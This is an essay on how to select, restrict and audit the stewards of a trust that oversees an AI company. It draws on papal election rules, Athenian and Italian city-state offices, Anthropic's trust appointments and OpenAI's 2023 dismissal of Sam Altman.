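In 1159 the cardinals split and elected two popes. The larger group chose Alexander III and the smaller chose Victor IV, who had the support of Emperor Frederick I. According to IntraText's *III Lateran Council*, the conflict between Alexander and Frederick ended only in 1177. Two years later, Alexander's church council decreed that a pope needed the votes of two thirds of the cardinals. Anyone who claimed the office with the votes of only a third faced excommunication.

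The council explained its reasoning in the decree, reproduced in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*. In other church elections, the "greater and the sounder part" of the voters prevailed, and a superior settled any doubts about which part that was. The cardinals had no superior, so they needed a rule they could apply just by counting votes.

The new rule let any group of more than a third of the cardinals block an election. When Clement IV died in November 1268, the cardinals met in Viterbo, north of Rome, and took until September 1271 to elect Gregory X. The town's magistrates eventually locked them in a palace, reduced their food and removed part of the roof.

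Gregory made a version of this treatment compulsory in 1274. The cardinals had to wait ten days for absent colleagues and then live together in one room. Nobody could send them messages, and their food came through a window. After three days they got a single dish at each meal, and after five more only bread, water and wine. They also lost their income from the church treasury while the papacy was vacant. The cardinals objected to the decree, known as *Ubi periculum*, but hundreds of bishops supported it, according to an encyclopedia article on it. The enclosure made bribery harder, but Gregory was mainly trying to prevent delay by making it unpleasant for the cardinals.

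In January 1276 the cardinals elected a pope under these rules in one day. That July they chose Adrian V after a hot week locked up in Rome. He suspended the rules and died before he could replace them, and his successor left them suspended. Several long vacancies followed, the last of 27 months. These are only a few elections, but the difference in how long they took is large. The suspension also exposed a weakness in the system, since each new pope can rewrite rules he has usually just suffered under. An AI trust's sitting members shouldn't be able to change the procedure that selects their successors.

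### How the cardinals reached two thirds

A two-thirds rule makes a result hard to reverse. If 50 of 99 electors can choose a pope, the 49 losers need to win over only one person to have a majority for someone else. If it takes 66, the 33 losers need another 33, half of the winner's supporters. In *Electing Popes*, Colomer and McLean (1998) explain the medieval reforms as a series of rational responses to political problems. The two-thirds rule discouraged rival popes but produced deadlocks, locking the electors in made deadlocks painful, and a new kind of ballot then made compromise easier.

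From 1294 the cardinals could use approval voting, as in Venice, with each voting for several candidates at once. Suppose 21 cardinals split evenly among three candidates and a winner needs 14 votes. If each cardinal names one man, every candidate gets seven votes and nobody wins. But when one camp also approves its second choice, that man reaches 14 and is elected.

Forty-one popes were elected by approval voting before 1621, according to the Center for Election Science's *The Early History of Approval Voting 1268 to 1797*, which draws on Colomer and McLean. Cardinals could name several candidates, but on average they named only 1.5 to 2. The Center, which campaigns for approval voting, credits it for the one-day election of December 1294. But Celestine V, who resigned after five months as pope, had just restored the rule that cardinals be locked in, so we cannot tell which change mattered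 more. Neither was enough in 1314, when armed men attacked the conclave and the cardinals fled. They took more than two years to elect the next pope, and did so only after a French prince locked them in.

In 1996 John Paul II tried a different remedy for deadlock. CLR Forum's *The Voice of Two Thirds Is the Voice of God* (2013) explains that after 33 ballots, a simple majority would be enough. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reported complaints that a group could stall until then and elect its own candidate. Among 133 electors, 67 could get around the two-thirds rule by refusing every compromise for about two weeks.

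Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007. If the deadlock continues, the cardinals now hold a run-off between the top two candidates, neither of whom may vote. National Catholic Reporter (2022) argued that both popes had made matters worse. With 133 electors, 131 would vote in the run-off, and 44 of them could block a two-thirds majority indefinitely, with no third candidate available. An AI trust could avoid both problems by replacing deadlocked electors with newly drawn ones, as suggested earlier, because a majority that waited would only bring about another draw.

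### The secret ballot and the sealed chapel

Before 1621 the cardinals often elected a pope by "adoration". A candidate's supporters knelt to him and hoped the others would join in, since no cardinal wanted the next pope to remember him as an opponent. Faction leaders could also see who had obeyed them.

Gregory XV made secret written ballots the normal method of electing a pope in 1621 and 1622. He also banned cardinals from voting for themselves, and each ballot carried the voter's name under a sealed fold to enforce the ban. In 1945 Pius XII removed the names and required one vote more than two thirds, so that a cardinal's vote for himself could not decide the election.

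The present rules come mainly from John Paul II (1996), in *Universi Dominici Gregis*. The cardinals swear to keep the election secret and to support no outside interference, including the crowns' veto described earlier. They may not use phones, send letters, read newspapers or watch television. Nobody may bring a recording or transmitting device into the Sistine Chapel, and technicians search it for hidden ones. The support staff also swear secrecy. Benedict XVI (2013), in *Normas Nonnullas*, made excommunication automatic for any who break the oath. Previously, the next pope would have chosen the penalty.

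John Paul also set excommunication as the penalty for cardinals who make pacts about their votes, and declared the pacts void even if the parties had sworn to keep them. Among religious men, this helps guard against bribery. A buyer can't sue over a broken bribe, so the seller's oath might be his only security, and the rule releases the seller from it. John Paul also voided agreements among the cardinals about what the winner would do in office.

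### One ballot, from writing to burning

In May 2025, 133 cardinals elected Leo XIV, so he needed 89 votes. Each ballot runs as follows:

1. Officials hand out the papers, and the junior cardinal deacon draws nine cardinals by lot. Three count the votes, three collect votes from the sick, and three check the count. No faction can arrange to supply the counters.
2. Everyone except the electors leaves. Each cardinal writes one name under the printed Latin words for "I elect as Supreme Pontiff", disguises his handwriting as well as he can, and folds the paper twice.
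3. The cardinals go up to the altar in order of rank, holding their papers where everyone can see them. Each swears that he is voting for the man he thinks should be elected, and tips his paper from a plate into the urn.
4. One counter shakes the urn and another counts the papers, still folded. If there are too many or too few, the cardinals burn them all and vote again.
5. The counters open the papers one at a time. The third reads each name aloud, so that every cardinal can keep his own tally, then threads the paper onto a string with a needle.
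6. The checkers go over the papers and the counters' notes. Then the papers go into a stove with the cardinals' own notes. Fortune (2025) explains that chemicals colour the smoke black after a failed vote and white after a successful one.

After the election, the cardinal in charge of the vacancy writes a record of each session's result and gives it to the new pope. The record is kept in a sealed envelope that no one may open without a pope's permission.

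Much of what people know about the 2025 votes comes from a book by the journalists Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué, which Lamb summarises in *How Pope Leo was elected*. More than thirty candidates received votes on the first ballot, but only Péter Erdő, Pietro Parolin and Robert Prevost, the future Leo XIV, got between 20 and 30. The cardinals had to repeat the fourth ballot because one of them had accidentally stuck two papers together. Prevost won with 108 votes.

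Drawing the counters by lot affected how some cardinals saw two of the candidates. According to National Catholic Reporter's summary of the book, Erdő had to read out all the names on the first ballot, and his voice weakened as he went on. Some cardinals thought he looked very old. Prevost drew the same job the next morning and impressed them. It is unclear whether this changed any votes, but an AI trust can avoid the problem by barring candidates from serving as electors.

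### Threats, payments and early deals

In 1378 the cardinals held their first papal election in Rome since the popes' long stay in Avignon, while a crowd outside demanded a Roman or at least an Italian pope. The cardinals, most of them French, elected an Italian archbishop, who became Urban VI, and the crowd broke in before they could announce the result. Urban turned out to be abusive and erratic. Months later, most of the cardinals declared that they had voted out of fear and elected a second pope, which began a schism that lasted until 1417.

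Locking electors in a building keeps messengers out, but it also lets a mob know where to find them all. The cardinals made matters worse by complaining of intimidation only after they had served Urban for months and had other reasons to want him gone. An AI trust should keep the location secret and interview each elector privately within a few days of the vote. After that, a claim of intimidation should require evidence from someone other than the electors.

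Rodrigo Borgia's election as Alexander VI in 1492 is the most famous case of alleged vote-buying. The diarist Stefano Infessura wrote that four mules carried silver to the house of Cardinal Ascanio Sforza. That story may be gossip, but Sforza did receive Borgia's old post as vice-chancellor. Historians still disagree about how far this was a sale, because a new pope had to give his former offices to somebody.

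A secret ballot offers little protection against this kind of reward, because a candidate who promises offices to all his allies if he wins doesn't need to know how each of them voted. The promise works best in a small group, where each vote is more likely to matter. If a candidate needs seven approvals from nine electors, and eight of them each have a 75% chance of approving, the remaining elector's vote decides the outcome about 31% of the time. For a pope who needs 89 of 133 votes, with each of the other electors having a two-thirds chance of supporting him, the figure is about 7%. A final draw among three shortlisted names, like Basel's, makes such a promise less valuable.

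John Paul excommunicated anyone who buys or sells votes, but he left the election valid so that nobody could challenge it. He evidently thought a pope who had bought his election would do less harm than two rival popes. That is reasonable for a church that has no higher authority to settle the dispute. Alexander's council faced the same difficulty in 1179. An AI trust answers to courts, so its rules can cancel a bought appointment.

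Romans also bet heavily on papal elections, which gave insiders a reason to leak and gamblers a reason to interfere. Gregory XIV banned the practice in 1591. Online betting on the 2025 conclave provides a rough test of the chapel's security. Parolin's odds on the prediction market Polymarket rose to almost 70% after the white smoke appeared, when Prevost had already won. Anyone with a reliable source inside could have made a lot of money by betting against Parolin, but apparently nobody bet enough to move the price.

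But for the sixteen days between Pope Francis's death and the closing of the doors, the cardinals could talk to anyone. John Paul's rules forbid pacts but allow an "exchange of views", and nobody outside a conversation can check which of the two took place. According to O'Connell and Piqué, more than twenty cardinals had quietly identified Prevost as the best candidate. They also report that an article by Piqué persuaded some Latin American cardinals that Francis had not wanted Parolin to succeed him, and that an online video of Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle singing "Imagine" lost him supporters.

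The enclosure also doesn't affect who becomes an elector. Francis had appointed 108 of the 135 cardinals entitled to vote, more than enough to elect a pope without any of the others. John Paul had capped the number of electors at 120, but a later pope was free to exceed the cap.

### Why a buyer needs proof

A secret ballot works against bribery because an elector can take the money, vote as he likes and lie about it, which gives the buyer less reason to pay. This requires that electors be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. An elector who photographs his paper before folding it therefore does much more damage than one who later describes his vote to a journalist, since the description could be a lie.

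This makes the phone found at the 2025 conclave more serious than it sounds. Security officials detected its signal just before the first vote, although the chapel had jamming equipment, according to Reuters' *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026). An older cardinal had left it in his pocket, apparently by mistake, and handed it over. But a jammer doesn't stop a camera, and a dishonest cardinal could have escaped detection by switching the phone off.

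The oaths have protected secrecy less well than the ballot has. O'Connell and Piqué relied on many unnamed sources for their account of what happened inside the conclave, and Condon (2026), in *Is conclave secrecy dead*, asks how such books affect the rule of law in the church. After the 2005 election, a diary with vote counts reached the journalist Lucio Brunelli. Daily Compass suspects that whoever leaked the figures wanted Benedict XVI to look like a weak pope, and mentions a rival account in which he won almost every vote. Reports of the first ballot in 2025 disagree about who was leading. Such leaks are nearly useless to a vote buyer who wants to check a particular vote, but they also give the public a poor record, because leakers may want to flatter or damage someone.

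The church can ask believers to trust that God guided the electors, although McLean, Lorrey and Colomer think medieval papal electors probably paid lip service to God's will at most and were really adding up interests. The public has no comparable reason to trust nine strangers who choose someone to oversee an AI company. It needs enough information to judge whether the process was honest, but nothing that would let the company check how an elector voted.

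### Shortening the gap between the draw and the vote

A cardinal may be a known elector for decades, but an AI trust can draw its electors shortly before it needs them. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each day of reaching a given elector and winning them over. The number is a guess, but the effect of time is clear:

| Days the company can reach electors | Chance of winning over each one | Chance of winning over at least three of nine |
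|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 13% |
| 7 | 30% | 54% |
| 14 | 51% | 92% |

Three electors can block every name. After two weeks, the company would also have about a 10% chance of having seven on its side, enough to put its own candidates on the shortlist.

The organisers could remove most of this gap by inviting thirty people from the pool to a hotel, collecting their phones, and only then drawing the nine. The other twenty-one would go home. Even a company that had learned the thirty names in advance wouldn't know which nine to court.

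The electors would then need several days to read about the candidates and perhaps interview them, with all outside contact going through the organisers. Being shut away that long would exclude some people with young children or sick relatives, so the trust should pay well and provide care. To prevent endless delay, it should set a fixed limit of perhaps five days and hold a new draw if the electors haven't decided by then. It should not copy the shrinking rations, because hungry people may agree faster but have no reason to choose better.

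### Devices and AI advisers in the room

A search for phones now has to include watches, glasses and earbuds. Some electors will need hearing aids or insulin pumps that transmit, so a technician should inspect these and switch off any functions the owner can safely do without. Federal law in the United States bans private use of signal jammers, so a trust there would have to use a shielded room and equipment that detects transmissions.

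Whether electors should be allowed to consult an AI is a harder question. If an elector asks a developer's chatbot about the candidates, the company that built it has an interest in the answer, and a rival's chatbot is no more neutral. Even an honest model might give two electors different impressions of the same candidate because they worded their questions differently.

Ten candidates' records run to perhaps a few hundred pages, which the nine electors can read for themselves in a few days, so the safest rule is to allow no AI adviser. If the electors need help translating or searching the files, they could share one model on a computer with no outside connection, but they should not ask it whom to choose. The model should use only the files, show every answer to all nine electors, and keep a log for an auditor.

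### Persuasion before the doors close

Sequestration can't remove an opinion an elector already holds. The article and video that affected the 2025 conclave reached the cardinals before they gave up their phones. Neither needed AI, but a company could now use a model to write a different message for each of 500 possible electors, based on what each has published, and keep up the conversation for months. It could also use friendly-looking accounts that never mention the company. Electors can recognise a bribe, but after reading a hundred slanted posts they may feel that they reached their view independently.

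Keeping the pool's names private would make this harder. The organisers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, as in the checkable draw described earlier, and reveal the names later. But some of the 500 names will leak, and a campaign aimed at the general public would reach many of the others anyway.

Controlling when people can raise accusations may help more. The organisers could publish the candidates' names a month before the vote and invite evidence about them, with a deadline two weeks later. Candidates would then have time to answer, and investigators could check whether a damaging video was real. The electors would receive the accusations, answers and findings in one file. They would also have to tell one another about anything they remembered hearing elsewhere, so that all of them knew about a rumour that only one or two had heard. This wouldn't stop a patient campaign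 to make one kind of candidate seem sensible and another extreme. The only good defence against that may be to draw electors with varied backgrounds.

### What to publish afterwards

With only nine electors, even the vote totals can reveal how individuals voted. If a company bribes three electors to approve a candidate who then gets only two approvals, it knows that at least one of them broke the deal. If all nine approve a candidate, the total reveals every elector's vote.

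Approval ballots can also reveal whether a bribed elector voted as instructed. With ten candidates, a company could tell each bribed elector to approve its favourite and a particular combination of the other nine. There are 512 possible combinations, so the company could give each elector a different one, and anyone who knew the combinations and saw the ballots could check who had obeyed. The cardinals' modern ballot avoids this because a second name makes it invalid. An AI trust could use a separate slip for each candidate and shuffle each candidate's slips separately, so that nobody could reconstruct an elector's full set of votes.

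| Information | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, record of the draw, names on the shortlist | Publish at once | Outsiders can check that the organisers followed the procedure |
| Electors' names | Publish after the vote | People can notice if electors later receive jobs or grants from the company |
| Log of outside contacts and AI use | Give to an auditor, who publishes a summary | It may contain private information |
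| Vote totals | Seal for ten years, unless a court opens them | They could help a buyer check votes |
| Voting slips | Destroy after an independent check of the count | They could carry signals or handwriting |

Publishing the electors' names makes it easier for a grateful company to reward them. But the company would probably find out who they were anyway, and other people can check whether the electors were rewarded only if the names are public.

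The votes can't be recounted later if the slips are destroyed, so the count has to be checked before then. Three people drawn by lot, who took no part in the first count, could repeat it in front of the electors, as the cardinals' checkers do.

The electors could also write a joint statement explaining why each shortlisted person was suitable and what doubts the electors had. It should not reveal how many electors held each view. A statement written by nine people who disagree may be bland, but the public would still learn more from it about why someone became a steward than Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation is required to disclose.

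## Limiting and auditing stewards after they are chosen

Even after an honest election, a company that couldn't reach the electors can try to corrupt the winning steward, whose name is now public and who will usually have a future job to think about. Older governments tried to limit this risk with short terms, audits, and rules about whom officials could meet and what they could do after leaving office. Most of these measures worked to some extent, but they often shifted power to people they didn't cover.

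### Scrutiny and audit in Athens

Before a man took up an Athenian office, a jury court examined him in a procedure called the dokimasia. The nine archons, the senior magistrates, also had to face the Council of 500. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the examiners asked a future archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs stood, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and served in the army. He had to bring witnesses, and the examiners then asked if anyone wished to accuse him. Originally, if nobody did, a single juror cast a token vote. By the 320s BC every juror had to vote, in case a dishonest man had got rid of his accusers beforehand.

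These questions checked whether he was a citizen in good standing, not whether he could do the job, and gave his enemies a chance to speak before he had any power. The citizens' assembly also voted ten times a year on whether the officials were doing their work properly, and could suspend a man and send him to trial.

The main check was an audit at the end of the term, called the euthyna. Ten auditors and ten advocates, all drawn by lot, examined each official's accounts and presented them to a court. A man convicted of embezzling or taking bribes paid ten times the sum involved. For lesser misconduct he repaid the loss, or double if he was late. For three days afterwards, any citizen could hand in a written complaint about anything else the official had done. The orator Aeschines explained in 330 BC that an official awaiting audit could not leave the country, make a will or dedicate his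 property to a god, so that the city could still collect any money he owed.

If an official cares only about money, a tenfold fine means that taking a bribe loses him money on average whenever the chance of conviction is above 10%. But his rivals could also use the audit against him. Demosthenes used one to accuse Aeschines of taking Macedonian money on an embassy in 346 BC. Aeschines first prosecuted Demosthenes's fellow accuser, Timarchus, for his private life, and Timarchus lost the right to speak in public. A jury narrowly acquitted Aeschines three years after the embassy, and nobody can now tell whether the charge was true.

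Fear of prosecution could also distort decisions. Thucydides reports that Nicias, who commanded the failing siege of Syracuse in 413 BC, refused to withdraw partly because he expected his own soldiers to accuse the generals of taking bribes to retreat. The delay helped destroy the army. An AI steward who expects a hostile inquiry might make the decision that is easiest to defend, even if another is safer.

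Athens tried to stop its clerks from gaining power while the officials above them changed every year. No one could be under-secretary to the same office twice. The rule had gaps, if we can believe a speech Lysias wrote for a prosecutor around 399 BC. The city had given Nicomachus, a former clerk, four months to write out its laws, and the prosecutor accuses him of stretching the job to six years and deciding for himself what the laws said.

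### The podestà, a hired outsider

From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city. He governed for a year, and later often for six months. He brought his own judges, notaries and guards, so he owed nothing to local families and did not need their men to enforce his decisions.

Genoa first tried this in 1191, after its leading clans had fought over who would be consul. The economist Avner Greif (2006), in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, explains why a foreigner with a small force could keep the peace. Suppose one clan can raise 100 men, its rival 90, and the podestà 20. If the larger clan attacks, the podestà and the rival together have 110, so the attack should fail. But 20 men are far too few to seize the city, so the clans have little to fear from the podestà.

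The stronger clan could offer Genoa's podestà, an outsider hired to govern the city, a reward for siding with it. In Greif's account this was not very tempting, because a clan that had won control of the city would have no further reason to pay him, while the city paid him well for leaving the balance of power between the clans unchanged. To prevent him from forming closer ties, Genoa barred him and his near relatives from socialising with its citizens, marrying them, buying property or doing business there. When his term ended, he had to stay while auditors heard complaints about him, and then leave the city for several years.

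Many podestà made a career of moving from city to city, and a bad audit could hurt their chances of another post. This gave them a reason to please future employers who had no part in the local quarrel. An AI trust could get some of the same benefit by choosing stewards whose careers lie in fields that developers don't pay for, such as aviation safety or the courts.

The system was weak because it balanced the clans without disarming them. Each kept building up its forces to be ready if the balance failed. In 1257 an uprising made a rich Genoese, Guglielmo Boccanegra, captain of the people, and the podestà became much less important. A magistrate who leaves within a year also has little time to learn how a city works and depends on local people to tell him.

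### Two-month terms in Florence

Florence replaced its whole Signoria every two months, filling 54 seats a year, so anyone who bought a majority would have to buy a new one two months later. Members lived together in the palace during their term, away from their families and businesses. Limits on returning to office, which also covered relatives, prevented even a man with many tickets in the bags from staying in power.

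This made it hard to sustain policy. Dante mocked the city for spinning threads in October that did not last until the middle of November. He was writing in exile and had a grudge, but his complaint is plausible, because a council in its last week was unlikely to start a difficult negotiation, and the next council would know little about any already under way.

People who did not have to leave gained influence. Coluccio Salutati, the chancellor who wrote the government's letters, served from 1375 until 1406, under more than 180 Signorie. The Signoria also met regularly with prominent citizens to ask for advice, and tended to invite the same men. Term limits also do not constrain someone who rules without holding office. Cosimo de' Medici dominated Florence for thirty years, although he sat as Standard-bearer of Justice only three times, for six months in all.

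In 1502, during a long war with Pisa, the Florentines stopped rotating their highest office and elected Piero Soderini Standard-bearer for life. He held the office for ten years, until a Spanish army brought the Medici back.

### The doge's oath

Because Venice elected its doge for life, it limited him through an oath rather than short terms. In this oath, the promissione, each new doge swore to a long list of restrictions. He could not open letters from foreign rulers or receive their envoys without his councillors, leave the city without permission, or accept more than trivial gifts. His relatives faced limits too. Mowbray and Gollmann note that laws prevented him from profiting from his position and that he had to pay state expenses himself, and they suspect that not everyone wanted the job.

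From 1229, two committees met whenever a Venetian doge died. Five correctors revised the oath for the next doge, usually by adding restrictions. Three inquisitors examined the dead man's conduct and could make his estate pay for any wrongdoing. They fined the heirs of Leonardo Loredan, who died in 1521, because he had not lived grandly enough for his office.

The correctors' timing is worth copying. They revised the rules while the office was empty and before anyone knew who would fill it, so no sitting doge could protect himself and nobody could aim a rule at a particular successor. The inquisitors reviewed a doge's conduct only after his death, too late to stop any abuse, but the risk of penalties on his estate gave a doge who wanted to leave his family rich a reason to behave.

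The restrictions also gave people less reason to corrupt the doge, because he had less power. That power went to committees, above all the Council of Ten, which handled state security. In 1445 the Ten exiled the son of Doge Francesco Foscari for taking gifts, and in 1457 they forced the 84-year-old Foscari to resign, although their authority to do so was doubtful. One of the heads of the Ten was a Loredan, from the family of the man Foscari had beaten in the 1423 election. Later writers, perhaps unfairly, described Foscari's removal as revenge. Even so, a body that can remove a steward needs members who have no old quarrel with that steward.

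### Short renewable terms and long single ones

The length of a term matters less than who can extend it and where the holder hopes to go next.

| Office | Term | Who could extend it | Where the next post might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Athenian magistrates | One year | Nobody | Another lottery |
| Podestà | A year or less | Usually nobody | Another city |
| Florentine prior | Two months | Nobody | The bags, after a wait |
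| Doge | Life | – | Nowhere |
| Anthropic trustee | One year | The other trustees | Anywhere, including Anthropic |

Anthropic's trustees are the only people in the table who need their colleagues' approval every year to stay. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article presents the one-year term as a deliberate form of accountability, which ensures that the trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. It also states that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about trustee appointments and consider their views. The directors and chief executive cannot veto an appointment, but if "appointments" includes reappointments, the people whom the trust is supposed to check can comment every year on whether each trustee should stay.

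Annual renewal can change the trust even if nobody is vindictive. Suppose half the trustees often ask awkward questions and have an 80% chance of renewal each year, while the others are easier to work with and have a 95% chance. Serving six years takes five renewals. About 33% of the questioners would last that long, compared with 77% of the others, so the questioners would fall from half of the group to 30% of those remaining. Some would also keep quiet to stay. These percentages are invented, but the questioners' share would shrink whenever their renewal rate was lower than that of the others.

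A single term of about six years removes this pressure. A steward could oppose both the company and the other stewards without needing anything from either. The drawback is that a lazy or foolish steward stays for six years, so an outside panel should be able to remove someone for stated reasons, such as an undisclosed payment or repeated absence, but not for an unpopular vote. Six years is also long enough to learn the work, which the Florentines never had time to do. If the terms end at different times, some stewards will always have experience.

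Long terms don't stop stewards from thinking about their next job. Governors of the US Federal Reserve can stay for 14 years and cannot serve a second full term, but most leave well before the end. A steward in the last year of a single term no longer has to please colleagues, and may be more interested in pleasing a future employer.

### A trustee joins the company

In January 2026, Anthropic's trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee. He was a former justice of the California Supreme Court and was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic (2026) wrote at the time that new trustees have no financial stake in the company, and that he would return to Stanford in July to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August, the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments.

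Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that Cuéllar would answer to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's stock market filing. Cuéllar thus went from a body that decides who supervises the company's managers to working for one of those managers. Less than four weeks earlier, when the trust appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) had described the trustees as independent of its management and investors.

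Anthropic treated the move as an ordinary senior appointment. Its announcement described Cuéllar's record in courts, universities and three presidential administrations, and Amodei praised his judgement and civic-mindedness. Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances and that no place mattered more for that work. The company added that he had stepped down from the trust, which would choose a successor by its normal process. The announcement did not mention a waiting period or when he and the company began discussing the job.

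The critics quoted that autumn mostly worried about other parts of the structure. Kahn reported complaints that the trust and the founders' planned voting shares would leave public shareholders with little say, and mentioned Cuéllar's departure only as the cause of a vacancy. loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

The move deserved more attention than that. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he may well be the best person for the job. But outsiders cannot check whether it influenced him, and every later trustee now knows that the company hires from the trust. A trustee who would like such a job has a reason to be agreeable even if nobody mentions one. The hire also gave the company an experienced executive and left a vacancy among its overseers, which they still hadn't filled in late October.

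### What a cooling-off rule would have required

A cooling-off rule bans people from taking certain jobs or offices for a set time after they serve. American law applies one to senior bank examiners, who hold a similar position. For a year after leaving the government, they may not take pay, as employees or consultants, from a bank they recently supervised. A one-year rule like this would have kept Cuéllar from joining Anthropic until August 2027, and a two-year rule until August 2028, but either would have let him go to Stanford as planned.

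A two-year ban seems better for an AI trust. The field changes so fast that a company can't be sure what sort of executive it will want in two years, so its hints about a future job would be worth less. The ban should cover pay, consulting fees and shares from every frontier developer and from their large investors and major suppliers. Otherwise a trustee could do a favour for a company and collect the reward from its biggest investor.

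The rule also has to apply before a trustee leaves. Senior officials in the US executive branch must report job negotiations within three business days and keep out of matters affecting the possible employer. A trustee can hardly keep out of matters affecting the one company the trust oversees. The simplest rule is that a trustee must resign before discussing a job there, and the two years start at the resignation. If the company approaches a trustee about a job and the trustee declines, the trustee should report the approach and the trust should publish it.

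The company should promise not to hire its former stewards, and each steward should promise not to work for the company or a rival developer. The company's promise is easy to enforce because people would notice a new executive, but a trust cannot bind rival developers, so the stewards' promise is needed as well. The agreement should let a court stop a steward from taking a prohibited job, because an Athenian-style fine of ten times the job's value would not be enough. If the job is worth $10 million, most stewards could not pay $100 million.

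The main drawback of limiting stewards' later jobs is that good people will refuse to serve. In the middle estimate of the pool given earlier, such a limit cut the number of candidates from 156 to 78. Paying former stewards during their two-year waiting period would bring back some of those candidates. With nine members on six-year terms, an average of three people would be waiting at any time, so paying each of them $400,000 a year would cost $1.2 million a year, which is negligible for a company of this size. The payment would still not satisfy someone who wants a later job for the work itself, as Cuéllar apparently did.

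A ban on jobs would still allow donations. Kahn reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that will, among other things, give to philanthropic organisations. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Two of the current trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, run nonprofit organisations. Nothing suggests that the fund intends to support either organisation, but a large grant could matter more to the head of a charity than a salary would. Neither the company nor the fund should make new grants to an organisation that a steward leads, during the steward's term or for two years afterwards.

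Stewards can also arrive with ties. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Christopher Stubbs joined the trust less than three weeks after Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced that he was giving up his post as its senior adviser on AI. In that post he had helped the faculty get access to AI models, including Claude. This tie is much weaker than employment, since he was acting for a customer, and the entry rules proposed earlier would not exclude him. But he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, and he should take no part when it compares Anthropic's products with a competitor's.

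### An audit that is hard to misuse

An AI steward's final audit should cover their conduct, not whether decisions such as approving a particular release were wise. The auditors would check whether the steward had reported gifts, job approaches and meetings with the company, and had stayed out of decisions where they had a conflict of interest. A steward who might be punished for an honest mistake would have the same problem as Nicias. A citizen oversight jury of the kind Bagg proposes could decide disputed cases, because the questions have yes-or-no answers that can be judged against a written standard.

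The trust could hold back a fifth of each steward's annual pay until the steward passes the audit, so that the auditors can collect a penalty without a lawsuit. Anyone, including employees, should be able to submit a complaint, but only within a fixed period of perhaps sixty days. The jury should then have to decide within six months, so that no steward waits three years for a verdict, as Aeschines did. In many public prosecutions, Athens also fined an accuser who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes. An AI trust should fine only companies and organised groups in this way, because the risk of a fine would deter the junior employees who are most likely to have seen misconduct.

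Senior staff in the secretariat should have fixed terms of about eight years and be subject to the same two-year wait and audit as the stewards. A director of staff who stays for twenty years, writes every briefing and then takes a job with the developer could do more damage than any one steward.

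## Checking that the chosen body holds real power

Honest selection and careful audits achieve little if the company can ignore its stewards, outvote them or abolish their jobs. Florence's Signoria kept most of its legal powers under the Medici, but the Medici decided how it used them. An AI company's stewards could similarly lose control to its staff, investors or founders, or to a government.

### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

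In November 2023 the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the business. They answered to no stockholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November, four of them voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

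Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati, who had sided with him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

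The directors had the right to fire Altman, and no court overturned the dismissal, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Many employees admired him, and they also stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Their threat to leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so they could have continued much of their work there.

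The directors also weakened their own position. They gave the staff almost no reasons, failed to win over the interim chief executive they had chosen, and told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement. A better-prepared board might have held out, but preparing would have meant talking to staff and partners beforehand, and one of them would probably have warned Altman.

People still disagree about why the directors acted. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, while Fortune cites reports that safety was part of the reason. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, including about the company's safety processes. If so, the two explanations are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety without information they can trust.

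OpenAI's overseers have since gained stronger formal powers. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker points out that Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To halt a release, the committee would have to overrule a chief executive who had already approved it, and the agreement doesn't make employees any more likely to support the committee.

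Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. That seems a good compromise, since he can hear what the company's directors hear without being someone the foundation might have to remove.

### Changing the trust without the trustees

In an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, as people gained experience with the trust and the company's technology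 became more powerful.

The lawyers called the stockholders' power to override the trustees "a kind of failsafe." Their case for it is reasonable. The trust was new, and its members had never done such a job and choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct them if they began to act foolishly.

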